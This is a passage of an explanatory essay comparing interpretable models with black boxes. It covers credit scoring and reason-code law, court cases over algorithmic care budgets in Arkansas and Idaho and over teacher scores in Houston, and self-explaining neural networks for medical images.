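A Duke-led team that included Rudin declined to build one. They instead submitted a two-layer additive model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The model groups related inputs, computes a risk score for each group and combines these into a final score. The team reported that it was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with.

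The full model is still a lot to read for one refusal, so the team added shorter explanations consistent with it. One kind is a rule that the applicant meets, chosen so that the model gives the same prediction to everyone in the data who meets it. LIME's local formula does not guarantee this.

FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. It gave the top prize to the team that scored highest in a test with data scientists, which measured how useful the explanations were when the model's prediction was hidden and how long they took to work through. Duke received the separate FICO Recognition Award. The outcome is decent evidence that a credit model can compete without being a black box, but weaker evidence that the explanations would help a refused applicant, because the judges measured their value to experts.

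### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Duke might have been lucky with one dataset. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere, in a fuller account of her theory about models of nearly equal accuracy. Together these form the Rashomon set, which contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one. If L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model in some large class, and ε is a small tolerance, the set contains every f in the class with

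L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

If the best model is wrong for 25% of applicants and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong for at most 26%.

Suppose the set of models that predict well is large enough to contain a ball, meaning a complicated model and every model within a certain distance of it. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, just as a gently bending curve may stay close to a very wiggly one. If the ball is wide enough, it therefore contains a simple function, which predicts well because everything in the ball does. A larger set can hold more such balls.

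Large sets of nearly equally accurate models are more likely when the outcome is noisy. Two borrowers can have identical files, and then one of them loses a job. When outcomes are this uncertain, a complicated model fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new people, so modellers tend to choose simpler models. A larger share of these simpler models have nearly equal accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, for example, boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

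A lender cannot take the theory's conditions for granted. The set has to be large, but size alone is not enough, because a large set could consist of many complicated models with no simple one nearby. The simple class also has to approximate the complicated one closely enough. The practical test is to search for a simple model and measure its accuracy, as programs like CORELS do for rule lists.

A large Rashomon set has an awkward consequence for reason codes, since equally accurate models can give different reasons. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula:

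score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization.

Li then trained several black-box models, all with low error, and applied SHAP to them. In the true formula, utilization (the share of available credit in use) has a slightly larger average effect than delinquencies, at 25 points against 24. The SHAP results for one neural network reversed this order, with 22.6 points for utilization and 25.4 for delinquencies. For another, the average effect of inquiries was 41.8 points, when the true figure is 37.5.

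The reversal is small, but it happened with an additive formula that contains no noise. Replacing the black box with a scorecard would make the reasons exact for that scorecard, but they would not be the only defensible reasons, because another equally accurate scorecard might deduct points for different factors.

### How much accuracy a lender gives up

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's earlier finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. The remaining difference could still matter to a lender, and black-box models have improved since Hand's comparison.

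Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) published a more recent comparison in *XNNTAB*, which introduces their own model, XNNTab. They measured macro F1 on seven datasets. F1 combines the share of cases assigned to a class that really belong there with the share of that class's members that the model finds. Macro F1 averages this over the classes, so a rare outcome such as default counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

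| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.657 | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Adult income | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Customer churn | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Spam | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| Car ratings | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
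| Forest cover | 0.838 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Gesture phases | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |

On German credit, logistic regression beats the random forest and the neural network but trails XGBoost, a program that adds up many decision trees, by 0.015. This gap means little because the dataset is small and standard deviations between test rounds were as high as 0.032 in the comparison. On gesture phases, where the task is to classify movements from sensor readings, the better of the two simple models trails XGBoost by 0.19. The gap on forest cover is about 0.10.

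This pattern roughly fits Rudin's distinction between noisy outcomes, which the inputs leave partly to chance, and outcomes that the inputs almost determine. Repayment is clearly noisy. When the inputs almost determine the outcome, as with images, a more complex model can capture real structure that a simpler one misses.

A lender's choice of simple model matters, as results on customer churn show. Logistic regression scores only 0.601 there, but a decision tree reaches 0.735 and nearly matches XGBoost. Rudin thinks the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity comes partly from treating linear models as the only simple ones.

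XNNTab performs well throughout, and Elhadri and colleagues class it as fully interpretable, which seems generous. The method first trains a neural network, then converts its internal signals into features and searches for short rules that describe when each feature is active. A prediction involves an average of 19 active features on the German credit dataset and 115 on the forest cover dataset. The researchers acknowledge that they find the rules after training and cannot always find one for every feature. Features without rules still affect the result, so a lender using XNNTab would be unable to state some of the reasons for its decisions.

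The seven-dataset comparison does not include an ordinary additive model with free curves. For such a model, Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce results from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that includes the EBM. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The EBM scored 0.928 on adult income, 0.898 on heart disease and 0.981 on card fraud, while XGBoost scored 0.927, 0.851 and 0.981. Logistic regression was close on heart disease and fraud but reached only 0.907 on income. These figures favour the EBM and come from its own developers, but Liyanage and Thayasivam got similar results when they ran the EBM themselves.

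Kruschel and others compared additive models more systematically. The EBM was among the models that no other additive model beat on both accuracy and interpretability. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe the study's results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between the two, but note that it used a narrow selection of datasets.

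Billa and colleagues' own study compared only interpretable models, across 216 datasets, so it does not show how much worse they perform than black boxes. For predicting a quantity, such as an amount of money, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) were fairly consistently the best. For yes-or-no outcomes like default, no model was consistently best, and measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably indicate which would be, so a lender has to try several.

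They also found that models that search for the smallest possible structure take much longer to train, and called this an "interpretability tax". For most lenders the extra training time is small. Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBM took about four minutes per training run on the income data, and 26 seconds after they tuned its settings.

Neither Elhadri and colleagues nor Liyanage and Thayasivam included tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can predict on a new one with little further fitting. These comparisons may therefore understate how well the best black-box models can perform. The public credit datasets are also much smaller than a large bank's records, in which a complex model might find patterns that can't be detected in so few cases.

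Even a small gap in accuracy can be worth money. If a bank makes a million loans of $10,000 each and a better model cuts defaults from 4.0% to 3.9%, a thousand fewer loans go bad, which saves $10 million before any recoveries. The bank could reasonably choose the better model, and Rudin's proposed rule against black boxes would not stop it, since the simple model does slightly worse. Lawmakers would have to decide whether exact reasons for every refused applicant are worth $10 million, and better benchmarks would not settle that question.

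### What federal law still requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to receive them. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score (Regulation B, reproduced by BankersOnline).

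The CFPB's commentary adds detail that bears directly on black boxes:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
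- If a person reviews a borderline score and then refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

These duties would have helped the woman in the earlier example whose file contained someone else's missed payment. If the missed payment was a principal reason for the decision along with her income, an American bank would have had to tell her about both. But the bank would not have had to tell her how many points she lost for the missed payment, so she could not have known from the notice alone whether removing it would reverse the decision.

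A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy the duty under Regulation B.

In a circular announced in May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders who tick inaccurate reasons for a refusal on the bureau's sample form. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

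The duty to give reasons still applies to lenders that use algorithms. Guidance explains a legal duty but generally cannot create or remove one, and the statute, the regulation and the commentary remain. The prospect of enforcement has changed, however. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritise action against firms that departed from withdrawn guidance. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) points out that state regulators, courts and people suing lenders may already have adopted the withdrawn positions.

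The same notice withdrew an advisory opinion on matching people to credit records by name alone and a circular on investigating disputed entries. For an applicant with a false entry, these two documents matter as much as the guidance on reasons, because citing the entry as a reason does not correct it.

If an additive model uses sex as an input, it is easy to see what sex contributes. In Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBM for predicting income, sex was the fourth most important input. When they retuned the model to narrow the difference between men's and women's predictions, sex dropped to tenth and AUROC barely changed. Lenders are not allowed to use sex to judge creditworthiness, so a regulator would more often be looking for a neutral input that disadvantages women indirectly. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed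 from Regulation B the "effects test", which had covered such indirect harm. A scorecard may now reveal a disparity that federal credit regulators have no rule against, though other laws may still apply.

### California's rules from January 2027

New California rules will give some applicants more than a list of factors. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* records that its board adopted the rules in July 2025. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must notify people beforehand, let them opt out (with exceptions), and give them access to information about how the technology is used.

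Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists lending among the significant decisions that the regulations cover. Even a spreadsheet can count as automated decision-making if it replaces human judgment, so a lender could not avoid the rules just by using a simple scorecard.

The right of access goes further than the federal notice. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a business must provide its purpose, information about the system's logic, the outcome and how the output affected the decision. This is closer to European law, which requires a firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A lender with a scorecard could answer by sending the applicant her points for each factor and the pass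 mark, while one with a black box would have to describe its logic in general terms or rely on a post-hoc method.

Many loan applicants may not benefit from California's new rules on automated decisions, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by a federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The consultancy Capco, which sells advice on such matters, argues in *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules* that this exemption protects lenders less than it used to, since many of their decisions now combine exempt data with other kinds. The limits of the exemption will probably stay unclear until the state's privacy agency or a court applies the rules to an actual refusal.

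### Whether disclosed rules invite gaming

Lenders have a reason to resist disclosing points, since an applicant who knows them might earn some without becoming more likely to repay. The invented applicant could borrow from a relative the day before applying and pay down her card. This would cut the share of her limit in use from 85% to below 30% and raise her score from 175 to 205, though she would owe the same total as before.

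If enough people did this, the input would lose its predictive value. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low balances and 4% of them default, while 200 have high balances and 12% default. If all 200 disguise their balances, the lender sees 1,200 applicants with apparently low balances, of whom 64, or 5.3%, default. It will then charge more or raise the pass mark, which will partly hurt the applicants who really did have low balances.

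The risk of gaming depends on the input. Applicants cannot quickly increase the age of their oldest account. They can go two years without a missed payment only by paying on time, which is the behaviour the lender wants to encourage. Rudin's general reply to the objection is that a good credit score should reward only changes that make a person more creditworthy. The card balance is vulnerable because the scorecard uses a single day's figure, and a twelve-month average would be much harder to fake. A lender can check a stated income against payslips.

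Secrecy also offers only limited protection. The law already requires lenders to name the main factors behind a refusal, and an adviser who sees many refusals can work out roughly how many points each factor carries, much as Rodríguez did with other prisoners' COMPAS forms. People who can pay for such advice would have an advantage. A lender could reduce the risk by showing each refused applicant only her own points and giving the full scorecard to regulators, although applicants who compared their points could still reconstruct much of it.

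Disclosure may still reduce accuracy. A lender might have to drop an input that predicts well but is easy to fake, or replace it with a slower measure that misses recent financial trouble. The benchmarks do not measure this loss, because the people in their data had no reason to change their answers to suit the model.

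## Home-care hours in Arkansas: a simple formula that officials could not explain

A scorecard explains a refusal only if the lender shows it to the applicant and the software follows it. In January 2016, Arkansas began using fixed rules to set disabled people's weekly hours of home care. The state did not publish the rules, and its software applied some of them incorrectly.

Bradley Ledgerwood, a local politician in the town of Cash, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, used to cover the maximum of 56 hours a week of care by his parents because a nurse had judged that he needed it. Under the new rules it covered 32, although his condition had not changed. His family reluctantly began to consider a nursing home (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven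 Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*).

### From answers to hours

The rules, called Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, came from interRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers. They worked in four steps:

1. An assessor interviewed the person and entered the answers to a long questionnaire into a computer.
2. The software picked out about 60 of the items, such as fever, weight loss or the use of a ventilator, and scored them.
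3. A flowchart used the scores to sort the person into a tier.
4. Each tier carried a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could not change.

Ledgerwood's tier came with 32 hours. The whole flowchart fits on about 20 printed pages.

Its designer, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, acknowledged that it does not calculate how many hours a person needs, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It estimates how much care one tier needs relative to another, and the state decides how many hours to attach. If a tier needs w times as much care as the lowest tier, and the state gives the lowest tier h hours, then

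hours = h × w.

In an invented example, a person in a tier with w = 3 gets 30 hours if the state sets h at 10 and 45 hours if it sets h at 15. A full account of why Ledgerwood was placed in his tier would therefore give only half of the reason for his 32 hours. The other half was the state's choice of h, which was a decision about money.

Small differences in the answers could also have large effects. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case against the state, found that a score of three instead of four on any of a handful of items meant dozens fewer hours of care a month for some people.

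Arkansas had a reasonable motive for the change. Officials said nurses' decisions were arbitrary and open to favouritism, and the federal Medicaid agency had approved the scheme on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. But almost half the recipients lost services after the switch, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit noted in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022).

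### The errors that came out at trial

In 2016 Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, sued in federal court on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90. The judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claim because his circumstances at the time gave him no standing to sue, according to Justia's docket for *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. The trial was therefore about Jacobs. De Liban said that when nurses were asked about the cuts, they had answered, "It's not me; it's the computer."

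At the trial, De Liban asked Fries to sort Jacobs's assessment into a tier himself, and Fries agreed. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had been using the wrong calculation and that Jacobs would get her hours back. De Liban replied that "no one in their agency caught it until we initiated federal litigation."

The Markup (2020) traced the mistake to the software vendor, which had installed a version of the flowchart that ignored diabetes problems. Fries later reported to the state that this had hurt about 19% of recipients. New York used the same version, so he did not call it an error, but he thought the version with diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better. The software also miscoded cerebral palsy, which Ledgerwood has, and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The vendor's president admitted that this was the company's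 mistake.

Fries could sort Jacobs by hand, so the rules were simple enough to explain a result to someone who knew them. Recipients did not know them. At one point before the ruling, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, and most of the nine were Legal Aid clients arguing about procedure. Giving recipients the correct flowchart would not have been enough either, because it would have been an unfaithful account of software that did not follow it.

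Fries has defended the complexity of his system by saying that his washing machine isn't simple either, but the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean. A recipient had no similar way to check whether 32 hours was right. Officials might have checked for her, but they did not understand the system well enough to explain it, according to De Liban in *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), Legal Aid of Arkansas's announcement of a second lawsuit.

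### What the courts did about it

The central issue in the federal case was due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In November 2016, Judge D. Price Marshall ruled that the state had not given people adequate notice of the cuts. He ordered it to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's benefits, refer to the relevant parts of the method, and be as specific as practical about the person's health. But he rejected the claim that the scheme lacked ascertainable standards, according to the judgment in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

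Arkansas could therefore keep the algorithm if it improved its notices. It began listing which answers had changed since the last assessment, then resumed the cuts. Tammy Dobbs, another recipient with cerebral palsy, got her hours back after the ruling and lost them again once the new notices were ready. The list was of little use to recipients whose answers had stayed the same while the rules changed.

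The seven plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, including Ledgerwood, had lost an average of 43% of their care. They based their case on the state's duty to consult the public before adopting a rule. They pointed out that the state's notice of the new scheme did not mention RUGs, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research site. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in November 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, and nine days later he found it in contempt for defying him, as Andy Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

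Arkansas could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment, because federal officials told the state that they would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. In 2019 the state moved to a different algorithm. Recipients also sued over the new notices and appeals, and the state settled for almost $500,000 and promised clearer reasons, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's account of the campaign. Nebraska now faces a similar challenge from Nicholas Bessey, who has developmental disabilities and is asking a court there to require an objective assessment process that satisfies due process (Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026)).

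### Idaho: a correct sum from a bad formula

Idaho's formula was simpler than Arkansas's. Its budget tool for adults with developmental disabilities began with a fixed amount and added or subtracted dollars for each answer on an assessor's form. For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before other adjustments. These figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* in K.W. v. Armstrong (2016).

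Anyone with the list of amounts could check such a sum. The problem was how the state had set the amounts. It started with the records of 3,512 participants, but the software could use only 733 because the rest had errors or gaps. State officials estimated that the tool would give between 10% and 15% of participants too little, but they never checked how many it did. Staff who reconsidered budgets by hand raised 62% of them before the state abolished that review. That is a poor result, although 62% is not the tool's error rate, since people who ask for a review probably have better cases than most.

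Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process. He also set out what a fair process would need:

- A notice has to say why a budget fell, including what the assessor relied on when changing a score.
- Participants must be able to see the scoring booklet behind their assessment and use the disputed parts at a hearing. A few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher objected that copying would cost it money, and Winmill answered that a protective order could limit the harm.
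- The state must define "health and safety", the test for getting a higher budget, which program managers had been applying by their own judgement.
- Before confirming a cut, the state must have a commitment from someone competent to help the participant appeal.
- The state must improve the tool and test it regularly.

In a partial settlement, Idaho agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods. The reforms have taken far longer to carry out than to win. The ACLU of Idaho, which brought the case, says the state has yet to introduce a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

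### Houston: a score that nobody could reproduce

Houston's school district used a score called EVAAS to identify teachers it wanted to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated it by comparing the growth in test results of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers with an index below −2 were in the lowest of five bands. The district's goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

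SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not verify the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. Even if a teacher had proved a mistake, the district would not have corrected it promptly. Each score depended on the others, so the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all the teachers, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

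In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but an appeals court had held that this was not enough, because the samples no longer existed and so the controllers could not have them retested. Smith held that due process likewise entitled teachers to check the accuracy of their scores themselves. SAS did not have to reveal its secrets, but if it kept them, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy".

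The opinion let this claim go to trial without finally deciding it. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to the union statement in Ravitch (2017), *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*. Smith threw out the separate claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A teacher could therefore have lost her job over a correctly calculated score that measured teaching badly.

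### Recomputing a decision or explaining it

The Houston opinion points towards a right to recompute, where the affected person receives the rule and the inputs and can rerun the calculation. This right might serve people better than a right to an explanation, since it doesn't depend on the operator's account of what happened.

A useful right to recompute has to include the official rules, in a form that someone else can program or follow by hand. In Arkansas, an explanation generated by the faulty software would have left out diabetes as well, and rerunning the software would have repeated the mistake. Fries exposed it because he worked from the rules and not from the vendor's program. Publishing the rules would also have settled whether leaving out diabetes was an error or a choice, which remained arguable because Arkansas had never said which version it was adopting.

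The Idaho case is less favourable, because the court found the state's notices inadequate even though they included copies of the assessor's form and the budget calculation. Participants had much of what they needed to check the sum, but they could not tell why an assessor had changed a score. Suppose an assessor lowers a man's score for dressing because of a remark by a care worker. Recomputing his budget will give him the same figure, but if he learns about the remark, he can call the care worker as a witness. In Arkansas, an assessor recorded a double amputee as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair, and a correct recalculation would have used the same answer. Recomputing K.C.'s budget would not have revealed that Idaho had built its formula from about a fifth of its records. To find that out, her lawyers needed documents about how the state made the tool.

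Few of the people affected could use either right on their own. The Idaho sum requires only reading and addition, but Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could handle an appeal without help. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. In Arkansas, a patient relative might work through 20 pages of flowchart, but a public web page that turned the 60 answers into a tier would be far more practical, and a state could build one cheaply. A Houston teacher would have needed SAS's code and the test records of other teachers' pupils, which the district could hardly release.

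In practice, a right to recompute mostly helps lawyers, unions and advocacy groups. It can still be very useful, since recalculating one 90-year-old woman's hours uncovered a fault that affected about a fifth of the scheme. But the others benefit only if the state recalculates everyone's hours. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* observes that when one person wins an appeal, the algorithm usually stays the same for everyone else. In emails about the cerebral palsy error, Arkansas officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts, though one official later wrote that compensation "feels like the right thing to do".

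A right to recompute is the better tool for finding faults in a calculation, and it should come with a duty to correct every result they affected. It cannot replace an explanation of where the inputs came from, which a disabled person or a relative is best placed to dispute.

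## Medical images: neural networks built to state their reasons

Idaho's budget formula added up answers that a participant could read and dispute, but software receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, often hundreds of thousands of them. A list of points per pixel would mean nothing to a doctor or a patient. Rudin's claim that simple models can match complex ones was about data made up of meaningful facts, so images are a harder test for self-explaining systems.

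Most software that reads medical images is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. The usual post-hoc explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that most affected the output. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* points out that a heat map centred on the edge of a lung nodule does not show whether the network responded to spikes, lobes, an irregular margin or texture. Concept bottleneck models and prototype networks try to build the reason into the calculation instead.

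### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first, g, turns an image x into estimates of named findings c, such as "bone spur". The second, f, turns those findings into a diagnosis y without seeing the image. The idea is older, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple way to convert an ordinary neural network to this form by shrinking one layer to one unit per finding and training each unit to match its finding.

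This requires training images that doctors have labelled with the findings as well as the diagnosis. When developers train both stages together, software adjusts f and g to minimise

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

For each image i, L_Y is the penalty for a wrong diagnosis and L_C is the penalty for getting finding j wrong. λ sets how much the findings count. If λ is zero, nothing ties the units to their names and the result is an ordinary network. Developers can also train the stages separately, training f on the findings doctors recorded.

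Suppose a hospital uses a concept bottleneck model to check a chest X-ray for pneumonia. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Much like the credit scorecard, the model's second stage computes a weighted sum, which gives the log-odds of pneumonia.

| Finding | Network's estimate | Weight | Contribution | After the doctor's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | −3.0 | −3.0 |
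| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Opacity (a hazy patch) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pleural disease (in the lining of the lung) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds | | | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Chance of pneumonia | | | 82% | 11% |

The doctor sees that the supposed consolidation is only a fold of skin and sets that finding to 0. The second stage recalculates, and its estimated chance of pneumonia drops from 82% to 11%. This gives the doctor an exact counterfactual explanation of how the finding affected the estimate.

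Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays, using a network that graded arthritis from 0 to 3 based on ten findings. Replacing two of the network's estimates with the recorded findings cut its typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No doctor took part, and the corrections came from the dataset, mostly from a single radiologist's readings. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate corrections can help, but not how often a busy doctor would make them.

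They also tried a post-hoc method, training a separate tool to recover the findings from inside an ordinary network. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true findings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck. Even accurate estimates from such a tool would not let a doctor change one finding and see the effect.

### Comparing parts with stored examples

A prototype network does not need anyone to label findings. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of birds. It classifies an image as follows:

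1. An ordinary neural network divides the image into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
2. For every stored example, or prototype, the software finds the patch whose numbers are closest. If the distance is d, the similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A near-perfect match scores high and a distant one scores close to zero.
3. For each possible answer, the software multiplies the similarities by fixed weights and adds them up. The highest total wins.

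During training, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same class, so users can look at it. In one photograph, the bird's head scored 6.5 for similarity to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing scored 4.4 for similarity to that species' wing. A radiologist would get the same kind of explanation, for example that the edge of a lump resembles the edge of a confirmed cancer.

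According to *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its decision is a simple weighted sum of similarities to real image parts. However, an ordinary, opaque network still produces the lists of numbers being compared, and so determines what counts as similar. Two patches might match because both show a ragged margin or because both came from the same scanner, and the displayed pair would look the same either way. Doctors may also find some of the examples unconvincing. Two radiologists who judged the prototypes of a network for three-dimensional breast X-rays generally found the benign ones more clinically acceptable than the malignant ones (*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*).

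### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

The two original papers reported small differences in both directions. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) compared a bottleneck with an ordinary network on about 40,000 chest X-rays and found a large advantage for the bottleneck.

| Source | Task and measure | Self-explaining network | Ordinary network |
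|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Knee arthritis, typical error in grades (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Koh and colleagues | Bird species, share wrong (lower is better) | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Bird species, share right, ProtoPNet's worst comparison | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Bird species, share right, ProtoPNet's best comparison | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Rafferty and colleagues | Chest X-rays, AUROC averaged over six labels (higher is better) | 0.797 | 0.683 |

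The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. A bottleneck also has more information to learn from than an ordinary network trained on diagnoses alone, since every training image comes with labelled findings. To test the effect of these extra labels, Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict the findings as a side task. Its error on the knees was 0.425, close to the bottleneck's, and it misclassified 16.2% of the birds, the best result of all. The extra labels therefore explain part of any advantage the bottleneck has.

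Rafferty and colleagues did not run that check, and they compared their system with InceptionV3, an ordinary network designed in the mid-2010s. They took both the findings and the diagnoses from the wording of the same radiology reports, and did not test the system on another hospital's images. Their result is good evidence that a system can name findings without ruining its accuracy on chest X-rays, but weak evidence that naming them improves accuracy by 11 points.

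*A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) describes a related design, in which specialised tools extract clinically relevant features and a second model predicts from them. This design did best on two of three tasks with tissue and skin images, and an ordinary network did best on the third. Newer ordinary networks have been tested on the knee collection that Koh and colleagues used, but *KneeFS-Net* (2026) reports its results in a different measure, so they can't be compared with those of the 2020 bottleneck. KneeFS-Net gave 70.3% of knees the correct grade and matched networks 9 to 35 times its size, which suggests that extra complexity gains little on that task.

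The main drawback of a bottleneck may be that somebody with medical training has to label every training image with ten or twenty findings. But Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the knee X-rays did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them.

### When the stated finding is not the real reason

Koh and colleagues also found that, with λ set very low, replacing the network's estimates with the true findings slightly increased the error on the knee images. Later researchers attributed such failures to concept leakage, in which the estimates contain information about the diagnosis that the findings do not.

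Suppose the hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to move, and these patients have pneumonia more often. The type of machine is not on the list of findings, but the network can still encode it by estimating opacity at 0.99 for images from the portable machine and 0.81 for the rest. Both numbers count as "opacity present", so the findings look accurate. If the second stage computes the log-odds of pneumonia as −9 + 10 × opacity, a patient imaged on the portable machine gets an estimated chance of 71% and a patient imaged on another machine gets 29%, although their reports list the same finding. If a doctor confirms the second patient's opacity by setting it to 1, that patient's estimate rises to 73%, even though the doctor only agreed with the reported finding.

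*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not a biopsy finding, so the network may encode signs of spread in its estimate of the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

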